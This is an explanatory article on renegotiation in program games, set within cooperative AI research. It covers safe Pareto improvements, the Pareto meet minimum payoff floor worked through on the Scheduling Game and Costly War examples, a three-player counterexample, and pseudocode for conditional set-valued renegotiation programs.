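# Payoff guarantees from renegotiation in program games: the Pareto meet minimum and why it cannot be exceeded

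## Bargaining between programs that can read each other

In a program game, each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action. Each program takes the text of the other players' programs as input and returns an action, and the actions together determine each player's payoff. Economists and computer scientists have written about such games since the 1980s because a program can contain a conditional commitment ("I do this if you have committed to that") that the other players can check by reading the code. A climate bill that binds one country only if other countries pass matching bills has roughly this form, as does a blockchain smart contract whose terms depend on other contracts.

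Two programs that can read each other's code may still make incompatible demands, and then both players lose. However, a program can include a renegotiation step, which runs only after such a failure and looks for an outcome that is better for both players. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) at the Center on Long-Term Risk worked out how good an outcome this step can guarantee if the players have not agreed beforehand on what a fair deal would be.

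Research on renegotiation in program games has been presented as part of "cooperative AI", the study of AI systems that interact in ways that lead to high social welfare. "Cooperative" here means only that the players reach an efficient outcome, and "efficient" needs an exact definition. Each player in a program game still pursues their own payoff, and nobody joins a coalition. Cooperative game theory is a separate subject that studies how coalitions form and how their members divide the gains.

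### Outcomes, lotteries and efficiency

A game specifies the players, the actions available to each, and each player's payoff for every combination of actions. Each combination is an outcome, and its payoffs, listed in player order, are its payoff profile. In the Scheduling Game, an example from DiGiovanni and colleagues, two people each have an AI assistant choose a time for their meeting. Three slots are free, and the meeting takes place only if both assistants name the same slot. Player 1 likes slot 1 best and player 2 likes slot 2 best, but both would rather meet in slot 3 than not meet.

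| | Player 2 names slot 1 | Player 2 names slot 2 | Player 2 names slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 names slot 1** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 names slot 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 names slot 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

In each cell the first number is player 1's payoff and the second is player 2's.

One outcome is a Pareto improvement on another if it leaves no player worse off, and a strict one if it also makes at least one player better off. An outcome is Pareto-efficient, or simply efficient, if no strict Pareto improvement on it exists, so one player can gain only if another loses. Slots 1 and 2 are efficient. Slot 3 gives the players equal payoffs but is not efficient, since moving from slot 3 to slot 1 raises player 1's payoff from 1 to 3 and leaves player 2's unchanged.

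The players can also randomise together. A lottery gives each outcome a probability, and a player's payoff from the lottery is the average of the outcomes' payoffs weighted by those probabilities. A fair coin toss between slots 1 and 2 gives ½(3, 1) + ½(1, 3) = (2, 2). A lottery that picks slot 1 with probability r and slot 2 otherwise gives (1 + 2r, 3 − 2r). The two payoffs add up to 4 whatever r is, and no outcome in the table has a higher total, so all of these lotteries are efficient. A player might ignore an unwelcome result, but Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, point to cryptographic coin flips and public sources of randomness, which let each side verify afterwards that the other has done what the lottery prescribed.

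### What conditional programs make possible

The standard illustration of a program game is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the version in Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021), each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1. Defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other does, so both players defect if they choose actions directly.

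Suppose the players now submit programs. In 1984 the economist R. Preston McAfee described a one-line program that cooperates if the other player's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 2, so neither has a reason to switch.

Player 1's program p₁ is a function from player 2's possible programs to player 1's actions, and player 2's program p₂ is a function from player 1's possible programs to player 2's actions. The pair p = (p₁, p₂) produces the actions p₁(p₂) and p₂(p₁), and Uᵢ(p) is player i's resulting payoff. The players know the payoff table and submit their programs at the same time. Every program halts when run against any other.

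*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) summarises a long series of theorems showing that conditional programs can support any feasible payoff profile in equilibrium, provided that each player gets at least what they could secure alone. In the Scheduling Game, that covers slot 1, slot 2 and every lottery between them. The theorems don't determine which of these the players will aim for, and players who aim for different ones can both end up with nothing.

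### Equilibrium when beliefs can be wrong

This danger does not show up in a Nash equilibrium, the usual solution concept, because each player's program is a best reply to the programs the others actually submitted. No player would want to change their program after learning what the others had submitted. For example, "always slot 1" against "always slot 2" cannot be a Nash equilibrium, because player 1 gets 0 and would have got 1 by giving in.

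DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore use a weaker concept, subjective equilibrium, in which each player's program is the best one given that player's own beliefs. Let βᵢ be player i's beliefs about the other player's program, expressed as a probability distribution. A pair of programs and a pair of beliefs form a subjective equilibrium if each player i's program maximises the expected value of Uᵢ when the opponent's program is drawn from βᵢ. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the beliefs are correct. Because the beliefs may also be badly wrong, many subjective equilibria are not Nash equilibria.

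A very wide range of programs is optimal under some belief or other, so showing that a program appears in a subjective equilibrium proves little. DiGiovanni and colleagues recognise this, and in arguing for renegotiation they aim to show something harder. For any beliefs that satisfy certain assumptions, and any program a player has in mind, they want to show that the player would be at least as content with a version that renegotiates.

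In their example of failure, player 1 considers two programs that player 2 might submit. The first is conditional: it names slot 1 if player 1's code reads "always slot 1", and slot 2 otherwise. Player 2 has good reason to write it, because it gets slot 2 against any opponent who gives way and still gets a meeting against one who never will. The second program is "always slot 2".

Suppose player 1 believes that player 2 submits the conditional program with probability q and "always slot 2" otherwise. Submitting "always slot 1" then earns player 1 3 with probability q and 0 otherwise, an average of 3q. If player 1 submits any other text, player 2 plays slot 2 in both cases and player 1 earns at most 1. So "always slot 1" is player 1's best program if q exceeds one third.

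Player 2 reasons the same way with the roles exchanged and submits "always slot 2". Each program can read the other's code, but neither uses it, and the meeting does not happen. Both players get 0, the worst result in the table, although each maximised expected payoff and both could have got 1 by meeting in slot 3. Two conditional programs would have done no better against each other, because each gives way only to a program that always names the same slot. Player 1's would have named slot 1 and player 2's slot 2.

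Miscoordination occurs when each player makes a demand that would fit some efficient outcome, but the demands are incompatible. In their 2024 summary, *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that greater capability is enough to prevent this, since even arbitrarily capable agents may start from different prior beliefs or reason differently when computation is limited. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni describes two AI systems, each able to lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. If neither can immediately verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand.

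DiGiovanni argues that if a system is known to drop its demand once it detects an incompatible one, the other side is invited to ask for more. Each side therefore has a reason to keep its own demand unconditional. These arguments establish that competent bargainers can miscoordinate, but not how often they would.

### Why the players cannot simply fix a deal first

The players could try to solve this by agreeing on one outcome, or one lottery, before anybody submits a program, but this fails when they disagree about what would happen without the agreement. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) illustrate this with Chicken, in which each of two players would like to dare while the other swerves, and both suffer if both dare. If each expects to dare successfully, neither will accept an even lottery between the two outcomes in which only one player dares.

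The same thing happens in the Scheduling Game. If q is above two thirds, player 1 expects more than 2 from "always slot 1" and turns down the coin toss worth (2, 2). If player 2 is equally confident, their expectations add up to more than 4, which is higher than the total payoff of any lottery in the game. At least one of them must be too optimistic, but neither has to believe the mistake is their own. Asking them what they expect doesn't help much, because a player gains in the negotiation by claiming to be confident.

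### Safe Pareto improvements

Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed a way around this in the paper mentioned earlier, whose journal version appeared in 2022. The players still bargain rather than adopt a fixed deal, but they change what each possible result of the bargaining leads to, so that no result is worse for anyone than it was before. Oesterheld and Conitzer call such a change a safe Pareto improvement, or SPI.

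In their example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert with oil beneath it. Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission whose judgment it trusts. Each commission can demand the desert or refrain, with or without an army. Having an army is better for a country whatever its neighbour does, so by default both countries raise one, and the commissions decide only whether to demand the desert. The parliaments then instruct the commissions to raise no army and to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were as bad as war, with a payoff of −3 for each side. Each commission now faces a choice with exactly the same structure as the armed one.

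| Who demands the desert | Payoffs by default, with armies | Real payoffs under the new instructions, without armies |
|---|---|---|
| Both | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Aliceland only | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Bobbesia only | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

If the commissions would have gone to war, their countries now get 1 each. In the other three cases nothing changes. The construction is designed so that a parliament can see this without knowing which case will arise. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the parliaments do not know how their commissions will play and assign no probabilities to the cases, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. Without probabilities, the parliaments cannot compute the expected payoff of the default and look for a lottery that beats it. The safest test left is that the change should hurt nobody in any case.

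Calling the improvement "safe" still assumes that the commissions ignore actions that are inferior whatever the other side does, and that they play two games of identical structure in the same way. Each parliament's new instructions must also be conditional on the other's, because a parliament that sent an army against an unarmed neighbour would earn 5. In a program game, each parliament can make them conditional by submitting a program that follows the new instructions if the other program is identical, and otherwise demands the desert with an army. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that players can implement every SPI this way as a Nash equilibrium of a program game, as long as the default already gives each player at least the lowest payoff the others could force on that player.

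DiGiovanni and colleagues restate the idea for programs in general. Let f be a rule that turns each player's program into a new one, so that the pair p becomes f(p). The rule is an SPI if Uᵢ(f(p)) ≥ Uᵢ(p) for every player i and every pair p, with a strict inequality for at least one player and one pair. It is safe because no player does worse, whichever programs the players started with. In the Scheduling Game, "if the slots differ, meet in slot 3" works this way once both programs contain it. Every mismatch rises from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and successful matches are unchanged.

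### From delegates to players with beliefs

A rule can meet this definition without any player wanting to adopt it, and Macé and colleagues see two related limitations in the original proposal. First, many SPIs are usually available. After a mismatch, the assistants could fall back on slot 1, slot 2 or a coin toss between them. All three beat no meeting, but the players will rank them differently, so they will disagree over repairs as they did over slots. Oesterheld and Conitzer themselves called this the SPI selection problem. Second, when each player must decide alone whether to submit a program that includes a repair, it is unclear which beliefs would make that the better choice. A player may fear that being willing to accept a repair gives away bargaining power.

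DiGiovanni and colleagues address both difficulties by placing the uncertainty with the players, who choose the programs themselves, hold probabilistic beliefs about what the others will submit, and maximise expected utility. Each player must therefore prefer renegotiation beforehand, based on beliefs that may be mistaken; it is not enough that everyone would benefit afterwards. The setting is still idealised, because everyone takes part, reads the other programs perfectly and knows all the payoffs.

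If players are certain that the others will not respond less favourably to a program because it renegotiates, each can switch, without lowering their expected payoff, to a program that guarantees a minimum payoff once everyone has switched. Each player then gets at least the lowest payoff they would receive in any efficient outcome, which is 1 for each player in the Scheduling Game. DiGiovanni has since said that the construction behind this result should be reworked because it invites exploitation. In bargaining games, the same assumptions do not guarantee a higher minimum, because some beliefs that satisfy them lead players to submit programs that raise their payoffs above it by at most an arbitrarily small amount, however many rounds of renegotiation the programs run.

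## Working out the payoff floor of a game

The guaranteed minimum depends only on the payoff table, so anyone who knows the payoffs can compute it before a single program exists. DiGiovanni and colleagues define it as follows. Let E be the set of efficient outcomes, and let uᵢ(a) be player i's payoff in outcome a. The payoff floor of a two-player game is

m = (min u₁(a), min u₂(a)),

where each minimum runs over all outcomes a in E. Each player's entry is the lowest payoff that player receives in any efficient outcome, and a game with more players has one entry for each of them. The technical name is the Pareto meet minimum, or PMM, after the economist Matthew Rabin, who used the same floor to study communication before a game.

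Computing it takes four steps:

1. List the payoff profile of every outcome in the table.
2. Add all the lotteries over those outcomes.
3. Discard every outcome and lottery that is not efficient.
4. For each player separately, find the lowest payoff among those that remain.

In the Scheduling Game, the list is (3, 1), (1, 3), (1, 1) and (0, 0). If we plot player 1's payoff horizontally and player 2's vertically, the lotteries fill a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 3). Slot 3 lies inside the triangle. Only the edge between slots 1 and 2 is efficient. Each player's lowest payoff on that edge is 1, so the floor is (1, 1).

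Player 1's entry in the floor comes from slot 2, and player 2's entry comes from slot 1. Slot 3 happens to pay exactly the floor, but the floor would still be (1, 1) if that slot paid (0.5, 0.5) or if the assistants could not choose it.

### The value of conceding everything

In a two-player game, a player's floor is what that player gets in the other player's favourite outcome. If the other player has several equally good favourites, the floor is the most the player gets in any of them. To see why this is player 2's floor, suppose some other outcome gave player 2 less than player 1's favourite does. Moving to player 1's favourite would make player 2 better off without hurting player 1, so the other outcome is not efficient. Allowing lotteries does not change the floor, because no lottery can give player 1 more than player 1's favourite outcome.

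In a two-player bargaining problem, the floor is what a player gets by conceding everything to the other player. Macé and colleagues describe the floor as the point from which each player could move to their own best outcome without reducing the other's payoff.

The main example is the Costly War game. Aliceland and Bobbesia are to divide a territory worth 100, and any split is possible. If they fail to agree, they fight a war in which each loses 50 in expectation. Every complete division of the territory is efficient, with payoffs (x, 100 − x) for some x between 0 and 100. Each country's lowest payoff among these divisions is 0, when the other takes everything, so the floor is (0, 0).

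The most natural reading of the war's cost is as a net payoff, which puts war at (−50, −50). Macé and colleagues treat the floor as an improvement on war for both sides, which fits this reading. Subtracting the 50 from an even chance of winning the territory would instead make war worth (0, 0), so the floor would be no improvement. The floor is (0, 0) on either reading, and would be even if war cost each side 500, because war is not efficient and drops out at the third step.

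### Where the floor is everything, and where it is nothing

In a game of pure common interest, the players rank all outcomes identically. Suppose that two assistants get (3, 3) if both choose slot 1, (2, 2) if both choose slot 2, and (0, 0) if they choose different slots. Both choosing slot 1 is the only efficient outcome, so the floor is (3, 3). Neither DiGiovanni and colleagues nor Macé and colleagues work through such a game, but it follows from the definition that its floor is full efficiency. The assistants might still name different slots by mistake, but renegotiation up to the floor would then bring them from (0, 0) to (3, 3).

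The Prisoner's Dilemma is at the other extreme. In Macé and colleagues' version, mutual cooperation pays (2, 2) and mutual defection pays (1, 1). If only one player defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. They don't compute the floor for this game, but it is easy to find. When only player 2 defects, player 2 gets the highest payoff in the table, so any change that helps player 1 must hurt player 2. The outcome (0, 3) is therefore efficient, as is (3, 0), and the floor is (0, 0).

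A guaranteed floor of 0 adds nothing, because no outcome in the table pays anyone less. Each player can already secure 1, the payoff from mutual defection, by defecting. The floor is so low because the definition counts every efficient outcome, including those that one of the players would never accept.

The floor is an improvement for a player who would rather give in completely than let the bargaining fail, but it adds nothing if giving in is worse than failure. Macé and colleagues give the example of mutually assured destruction. If both sides would rather yield to any demand than be annihilated, guaranteeing the floor rules out annihilation.

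### Measuring how much the floor is worth

A floor of 1 in one game and 0 in another may be equally good. To compare them, we can measure how far the floor takes a player from the default payoff towards the best payoff that player could get. Let dᵢ be player i's payoff in the default outcome, bᵢ the best payoff, and mᵢ the floor. The share is

(mᵢ − dᵢ) / (bᵢ − dᵢ).

DiGiovanni and colleagues do not use this measure, but all the figures come from payoffs already given. The four games so far are symmetric, so each game's figure is the same for both players.

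| Game and default outcome | Default payoff | Floor | Best payoff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling Game, different slots | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1/3 |
| Costly War, war | −50 | 0 | 100 | 1/3 |
| Common interest, different slots | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, both defect | 1 | 0 | 3 | −1/2 |

A negative share means the floor is below the default. The player then keeps the default payoff, because renegotiation only moves to outcomes that leave nobody worse off.

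The first two shares agree because the two games have the same triangle of possible payoffs on different scales, and changing the scale doesn't affect the share. Multiplying every payoff in the Scheduling Game by 50 and then subtracting 50 changes the payoffs for no meeting to (−50, −50), the payoffs from war. Slot 1 becomes (100, 0) and slot 2 becomes (0, 100), the payoffs when one nation surrenders completely. Slot 3 becomes (0, 0).

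This also shows why adding up the players' payoffs is misleading. A player who maximises expected utility makes the same choices if we multiply all of that player's payoffs by a positive number or add a constant to them, so the players' payoffs have no common unit. In the Scheduling Game, the floor adds up to 2 and every efficient outcome adds up to 4, so the floor is half of the available total. If we multiply player 2's payoffs by 10, slot 1 gives (3, 10), slot 2 gives (1, 30), and the floor is (1, 10). The floor now adds up to 11 out of a possible 31, or about 35%, although neither player's preferences have changed and each player's floor is still one third of that player's best payoff.

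The share depends on the default, so a high share may only mean that the default was terrible. If war cost each nation 500 instead of 50, the share in Costly War would rise from 1/3 to 5/6, but the floor would still leave each nation with nothing. Equal shares also do not mean that the players gain equally, since comparing their gains would again require a common unit.

### One lopsided outcome

Because a two-player floor depends only on each player's favourite outcome, a single new option can change it a lot. Suppose the Scheduling Game has a fourth slot, which pays (10, 0.2) if both assistants name it. This outcome is now player 1's favourite, so player 2's floor drops from 1 to 0.2, and player 2's share falls from 1/3 to 1/15. Player 1's floor stays at 1, but player 1's share also falls, from 1/3 to 1/10, because player 1's best payoff is now 10.

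The new slot also makes better compromises possible. An even lottery between slots 2 and 4 gives payoffs of (5.5, 1.6), which both players prefer to slot 1, so slot 1 is no longer efficient. But the floor guarantees player 2 less than it did before the slot was added.

Player 1 doesn't need to gain much for this to happen. A fourth slot with payoffs (3.01, 0) would reduce player 2's floor to 0, because player 1 would slightly prefer it to slot 1. A slot with payoffs (2.99, 0) would leave both floors unchanged, because both players would prefer slot 1. A small error in estimating one player's payoffs can therefore produce a large error in the other player's floor.

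The same applies to deciding which outcomes belong in the game. The floor in Costly War is (0, 0) only if the most a nation can concede is the whole territory. Suppose a nation could also pay tribute of up to 50. Aliceland's favourite outcome would then be (150, −50), Bobbesia's would be (−50, 150), and the floor would be (−50, −50). That is also the payoff of war, so a guarantee of the floor would be no better than war. Leaving out the most extreme concession when computing a floor makes the guarantee look better than it is.

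### Whether the players can reach the floor

The floor combines payoffs from different outcomes, so there may be no single outcome that gives every player exactly their floor payoff. This matters because the renegotiating programs that DiGiovanni and colleagues construct are meant to meet at the point that gives each player the larger of their default and floor payoffs. If the default is below the floor for everyone, that point is the floor itself.

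Two players who can use lotteries can reach the floor whenever some outcome pays both of them less than the floor. On the plot, player 1's favourite outcome lies directly to the right of the floor, because it pays player 2 exactly the floor. Player 2's favourite likewise lies directly above the floor. A line from the lower outcome through the floor continues up and to the right, so it crosses the segment joining the two favourites. The players can reach the crossing point with a lottery between their favourites, and they can reach the floor with a further lottery between that lottery and the lower outcome.

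In the Scheduling Game, the line from (0, 0) through the floor at (1, 1) meets the segment at (2, 2), the payoffs from a fair coin toss between slots 1 and 2. The floor is halfway along, so even without slot 3 the assistants could reach it by cancelling the meeting with probability one half and otherwise tossing the coin. The equivalent in Costly War is war with probability one half and an equal split otherwise, which gives (0, 0). Leaving the territory unclaimed and not fighting would give the same payoffs, if the nations can do that.

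Sometimes the default pays one player, say player 1, less than the floor and pays player 2 more. Some efficient outcome or lottery always pays player 2 the same as the default and player 1 at least the floor. Mixing it with the default can give player 1 exactly the floor without changing player 2's payoff. So with two players the meeting point always exists, provided lotteries are available. Macé and colleagues assume they are, and DiGiovanni and colleagues assume continuous action sets, which they treat as a substitute for joint randomisation.

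### Three players

Adding a third player makes even the floor harder to find. Suppose the possible payoffs are (4, 0, 1), (0, 4, 1) and (3, 3, 0). Player 3's floor is 0, because the compromise between players 1 and 2, (3, 3, 0), is efficient and gives player 3 nothing. Checking only the other players' favourite outcomes would wrongly give a floor of 1, since player 3 gets 1 in both.

Lotteries can now also change the floor. If the compromise paid (1.5, 1.5, 0), a coin toss between the first two outcomes would pay (2, 2, 1), which is better for all three players. The compromise would then be inefficient, and player 3's floor would rise to 1. Skipping the second step and looking only at the three listed outcomes would still put that floor at 0.

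Reaching the floor is the more serious difficulty. Consider lotteries over three outcomes that pay (0, 0, 0), (2, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 5), where the first is the default. The efficient lotteries are those that give the default no probability. Among these, player 1's lowest payoff is 1, at (1, 2, 5), and players 2 and 3 each get their lowest payoff, also 1, at (2, 1, 1), so the floor is (1, 1, 1).

Let s be the probability of (2, 1, 1) and t the probability of (1, 2, 5). Player 1 gets 2s + t, player 2 gets s + 2t, and player 3 gets s + 5t. If players 1 and 2 both get exactly 1, s and t must each be one third. Player 3 then gets 2, so no lottery pays (1, 1, 1).

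At first sight this looks harmless, because (1, 1, 2) gives everyone at least the floor. However, in the construction each player agrees to add only certain improvements on the default to what they will accept. When the default is below the floor for everyone, these are the outcomes that pay every other player exactly the floor and pay the player in question at least the floor. The restriction is there to protect the player's bargaining position. Here is what it allows each of them:

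- Player 1 needs players 2 and 3 to get exactly 1. Only (2, 1, 1) does this.
- Player 2 needs players 1 and 3 to get exactly 1. This requires s = 4/9 and t = 1/9, which pays player 2 only 2/3. Nothing qualifies.
- Player 3 needs players 1 and 2 to get exactly 1. Only (1, 1, 2) does this.

No outcome is acceptable to all three on these terms. Unless their programs already accepted some other outcome in common, the players stay at (0, 0, 0), although they could all have had at least 1.

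DiGiovanni and colleagues say that the extension from two players to more raises no qualitatively new challenges. Their theorem requires every player to have at least one improvement of this kind, a condition they present as a consequence of continuous action sets. But in the example, player 2 has no such improvement even though the range of lotteries is continuous. With three or more players, then, the requirement is a separate condition to check for each game.

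One way to meet it is free disposal, which means that any player can discard part of their own payoff without affecting anyone else's. In the example, player 3 could discard 1 from (1, 1, 2), leaving (1, 1, 1), which all three players could accept. The same move works in every game. Every efficient outcome gives each player at least the floor, so the players can start from any efficient outcome that is at least as good as the default for everyone and discard whatever they have above the point where their programs are meant to meet. Free disposal doesn't change the floor, because discarding payoff never creates a new efficient outcome.

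Whether a player can give up part of its payoff without reducing the others' payoffs depends on what the payoff consists of. A company can give up money, and a country can leave land unused. But if player 3's payoff comes from something all three players share, such as cleaner air, player 3 may have no way to do this.

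## Writing a program that renegotiates

If one program always demands slot 1 and the other always demands slot 2, both players of the Scheduling Game get 0, although the floor is (1, 1). To do better, each program needs instructions for what to do when the demands clash. DiGiovanni and colleagues start with a simple set of instructions and extend it wherever it fails. In the examples below, the players can use lotteries, and the default outcome is the missed meeting, (0, 0), unless stated otherwise.

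### One proposal per program

The simplest design takes the program a player would otherwise have submitted, called the default program, and wraps it in code that contains a renegotiation function, rn. This function maps every outcome a to an outcome rn(a) that is at least as good for both players, and for at least one a, rn(a) is strictly better for at least one of them. In the Scheduling Game, for example, a renegotiation function could have both players choose slot 3 if their slots differ and change nothing otherwise.

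Player 1's program then takes these steps, which DiGiovanni and colleagues call Algorithm 1:

1. Check whether player 2's program also consists of a default program and a renegotiation function in this format. If it does not, run the default program against it and play the resulting action.
2. If it does, run the two default programs against each other. The result is the default outcome.
3. Apply both renegotiation functions to the default outcome. If they return the same outcome, play player 1's part of it.
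4. If they return different outcomes, play player 1's part of the default outcome.

Suppose both players wrap their demands for slots 1 and 2 and use the slot 3 function. Step 2 produces a clash, both functions return slot 3, and the assistants meet there, with payoffs of (1, 1).

The programs calculate the conflict but never carry it out. Oesterheld and Conitzer discuss repairs of this kind, in which the players' representatives bargain as usual and, if they end in conflict, a better outcome replaces it. They caution that the possibility of a repair must not change the value of the other outcomes. In Chicken, for example, a driver wins admiration by accepting a grave risk, and may win little if everyone knows that the crash will never happen.

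Step 2 runs the default programs rather than the wrapped ones because two wrapped programs that ran each other would never finish. Running the defaults also preserves the original bargaining. For example, the conditional program from earlier gives way only to the text "always slot 1". If player 2 wraps it and player 1 wraps "always slot 1", the conditional program receives only player 1's default program as input. It therefore gives way, and the assistants meet in slot 1, as they would have without the wrappers.

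A player can also renegotiate without changing its goals. In *Update for readers*, a 2026 revision of Macé and colleagues' summary with a discussion attached, the lead author explains that renegotiation can stay within the bargaining. Oesterheld and Conitzer's parliaments, by contrast, had to tell their commissions to treat an unarmed clash as if it were war.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove in Proposition 1 that wrapping both programs with the same renegotiation function is a safe Pareto improvement. For the proof, let p be any pair of programs and a(p) the outcome they produce. After wrapping, both programs pass the check in step 1, and step 2 returns a(p). Both then apply the same function, so they play rn(a(p)), which by definition is at least as good as a(p) for each player. The function also strictly improves at least one outcome, so two programs that always play that outcome gain from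 the wrapping.

The proposition compares the case where both players wrap their programs with the case where neither does. A player who is the only one to wrap can end up worse off. Suppose player 2 submits the conditional program without a wrapper. That program checks for the exact text "always slot 1", which player 1's wrapped program doesn't match. Player 2's program therefore names slot 2, player 1's falls back on slot 1, and player 1 gets 0 instead of 3. With more than two players, one unwrapped program stops all the others from renegotiating.

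### Which improvement to propose

Proposition 1 holds for every renegotiation function, so the players can't use it to choose one. Suppose player 1's function replaces a missed meeting with a lottery that picks slot 1 with probability ¾ and slot 2 otherwise, which pays (2.5, 1.5). Player 2's function reverses the probabilities and proposes (1.5, 2.5). Either lottery would give each player at least 1.5, but because the proposals differ, both programs go to step 4 and both players stay at 0. Proposals of (2, 2) and (2.01, 1.99) would also fail, because step 3 requires an exact match.

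This is the SPI selection problem, which Oesterheld and Conitzer illustrate by extending their desert example. Suppose each commission can make a second kind of unarmed demand, and Aliceland annexes the desert peacefully if both make it. Aliceland then prefers a repair that uses the new demand, and Bobbesia prefers the old one.

Finding an improvement is comparatively easy. For a game written as a payoff table, Oesterheld and Conitzer show that linear programming can determine in polynomial time whether some lottery improves on a given outcome. Getting two players with opposed preferences to name the same improvement is harder.

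One of Oesterheld and Conitzer's two partial answers is to accept whatever repair the other side demands, provided that no further safe improvement on it is possible. A compliant player 2 would accept (2.5, 1.5) and gain 1.5. However, an opponent who expects compliance can demand slot 1 and leave player 2 with 1. Also, if both players are compliant, neither makes a demand for the other to accept.

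They also suggest that players of a symmetric game may settle on a symmetric repair because it stands out. The Scheduling Game has at least two such repairs, slot 3 and the fair coin toss. DiGiovanni and colleagues imagine both players choosing slot 3 because it seems fair enough, although the coin toss would give each twice as much. If one player proposed slot 3 and the other the coin toss, both would again get 0. Macé and colleagues note that most bargaining problems are not symmetric.

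### Accepting a set of outcomes

A program is more likely to find a match if it accepts many outcomes instead of naming one. Its renegotiation set contains all the outcomes it accepts as improvements on the default, and the outcomes in both players' sets form the agreement set. If the agreement set is not empty, a shared rule called the selection function picks one outcome from it, which must be efficient among the outcomes in that set.

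Macé and colleagues give the example of a player who accepts any outcome that pays the other player no more than some cap. If player 1 caps player 2's payoff at 1.5, player 1's set still contains the earlier proposal of (2.5, 1.5), but also outcomes that are worse for player 1. If player 2 caps player 1's payoff at 1.5 as well, the agreement set consists of the outcomes that pay neither player more than 1.5. Its best point is (1.5, 1.5), which the assistants can reach by tossing a coin to decide between slot 3 and a second coin toss, which picks slot 1 or slot 2.

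Each player thus gets 1.5 where the exact proposals produced 0. Other caps give the following results.

| Player 1's cap on player 2's payoff | Player 2's cap on player 1's payoff | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8, 0.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2, 2 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | an efficient lottery between (1.5, 2.5) and (2.5, 1.5) |
| 1 | 3 | 3, 1 |

The last row matches an example from DiGiovanni and colleagues. Player 1 thinks that slot 2 is probably the only efficient outcome player 2 will accept, but that player 2 may also accept slot 1. A cap of 1 suits player 1 in both cases, because player 1 earns 3 if player 2 accepts slot 1 and still earns 1 if player 2 also sets a cap of 1.

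Player 1 can accept the worse outcomes as fallbacks here without giving up the best deal. Slot 1 is at least as good for both players as everything else in player 1's set, so the selection function has to pick it whenever player 2 accepts it.

But using sets does not guarantee that players get at least the floor. With caps of 0.8, both players end up below it. The sets may also fail to overlap. If each player accepts only outcomes that pay them at least 2.5, they need a total of 5 in a game where payoffs never total more than 4. The agreement set is then empty, and both get 0.

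### Making the set depend on the other program

Both players could probably prevent this by always adding the floor, (1, 1), to their sets, which would make the sets overlap after every missed meeting, but a player who adds the floor may lose a better deal. DiGiovanni and colleagues show this loss in a diagram, and it is easy to reproduce with numbers.

Suppose player 1's program accepts only outcomes that give player 2 at most 0.8. Player 1's favourite among them is (2.4, 0.8), which the assistants can reach by meeting in slot 1 with probability 80% and cancelling otherwise. Player 1 considers that player 2 might submit either a rigid program, which accepts only (1, 1), or a flexible program, which also accepts (2.4, 0.8).

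| Player 1's set | Player 1's payoff against the rigid program | Player 1's payoff against the flexible program |
|---|---|---|
| Never includes the floor | 0 | 2.4 |
| Always includes the floor | 1 | 1, if the selection function picks the floor |
| Includes the floor only against the rigid program | 1 | 2.4 |

Adding the floor lets player 1 avoid a missed meeting against the rigid program. Against the flexible program, it puts both (2.4, 0.8) and (1, 1) in the agreement set. Neither is better for both players, so the selection function may pick either. If it picks (1, 1), player 1 gets 1 instead of 2.4.

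Let q be the probability that player 2 submits the flexible program. Player 1 earns 2.4q on average without the floor and 1 with it. If player 1 thinks q is above 5/12, they therefore leave the floor out and risk getting nothing.

A program can avoid this choice by following the last row of the table, but only if its renegotiation set depends on the other program. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore replace the fixed set with a function. Player 1's function RN¹ takes player 2's function RN² and the default outcome a as inputs, and returns the set RN¹(RN², a). Every outcome in this set must still be at least as good as a for both players.

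RN¹ receives the function RN², not the set that RN² returns. To find out whether player 2 accepts (2.4, 0.8), player 1's function may have to run player 2's, which may in turn run player 1's, and so on without end. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe the same problem in other program games and list several known solutions. The simplest is to compare the text of the programs instead of running them. In another, each program usually simulates the other but, with a small probability, returns a fixed answer instead, so the chain eventually stops. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that all programs halt and do not build a particular solution into their programs.

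### The complete program

With these changes, Algorithm 1 becomes Algorithm 2, which DiGiovanni and colleagues call conditional set-valued renegotiation. Player 1's version looks like this, with "sel" standing for the selection function:

```
1  if player 2's program has the form of Algorithm 2:
2      a ← outcome of the two default programs
3      I ← RN¹(RN², a) ∩ RN²(RN¹, a)
4      if I is not empty:
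5          a ← sel(I)
6      return player 1's action in a
7  else:
8      return the default program's action against player 2's program
```

As before, lines 1 and 2 check the format of player 2's program and then calculate what the default programs would do against each other. A program that behaves identically but has a different structure fails the check. DiGiovanni and colleagues leave less exact ways of recognising another renegotiating program to later work.

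**Line 3** calculates both renegotiation sets and their intersection, the agreement set I. Player 1's program can calculate player 2's set because it has player 2's code.

If the sets overlap, lines 4 and 5 replace the default outcome with the one the selection function returns. Otherwise, *a* remains the default outcome.

**Line 6** returns player 1's action in the current outcome *a*. Player 2's program makes the same calculation from the same inputs and returns player 2's action in *a*, so the two actions produce that outcome without the programs exchanging messages.

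**Lines 7 and 8** apply when player 2's program does not have the required format. Player 1's program then does what its default program would have done.

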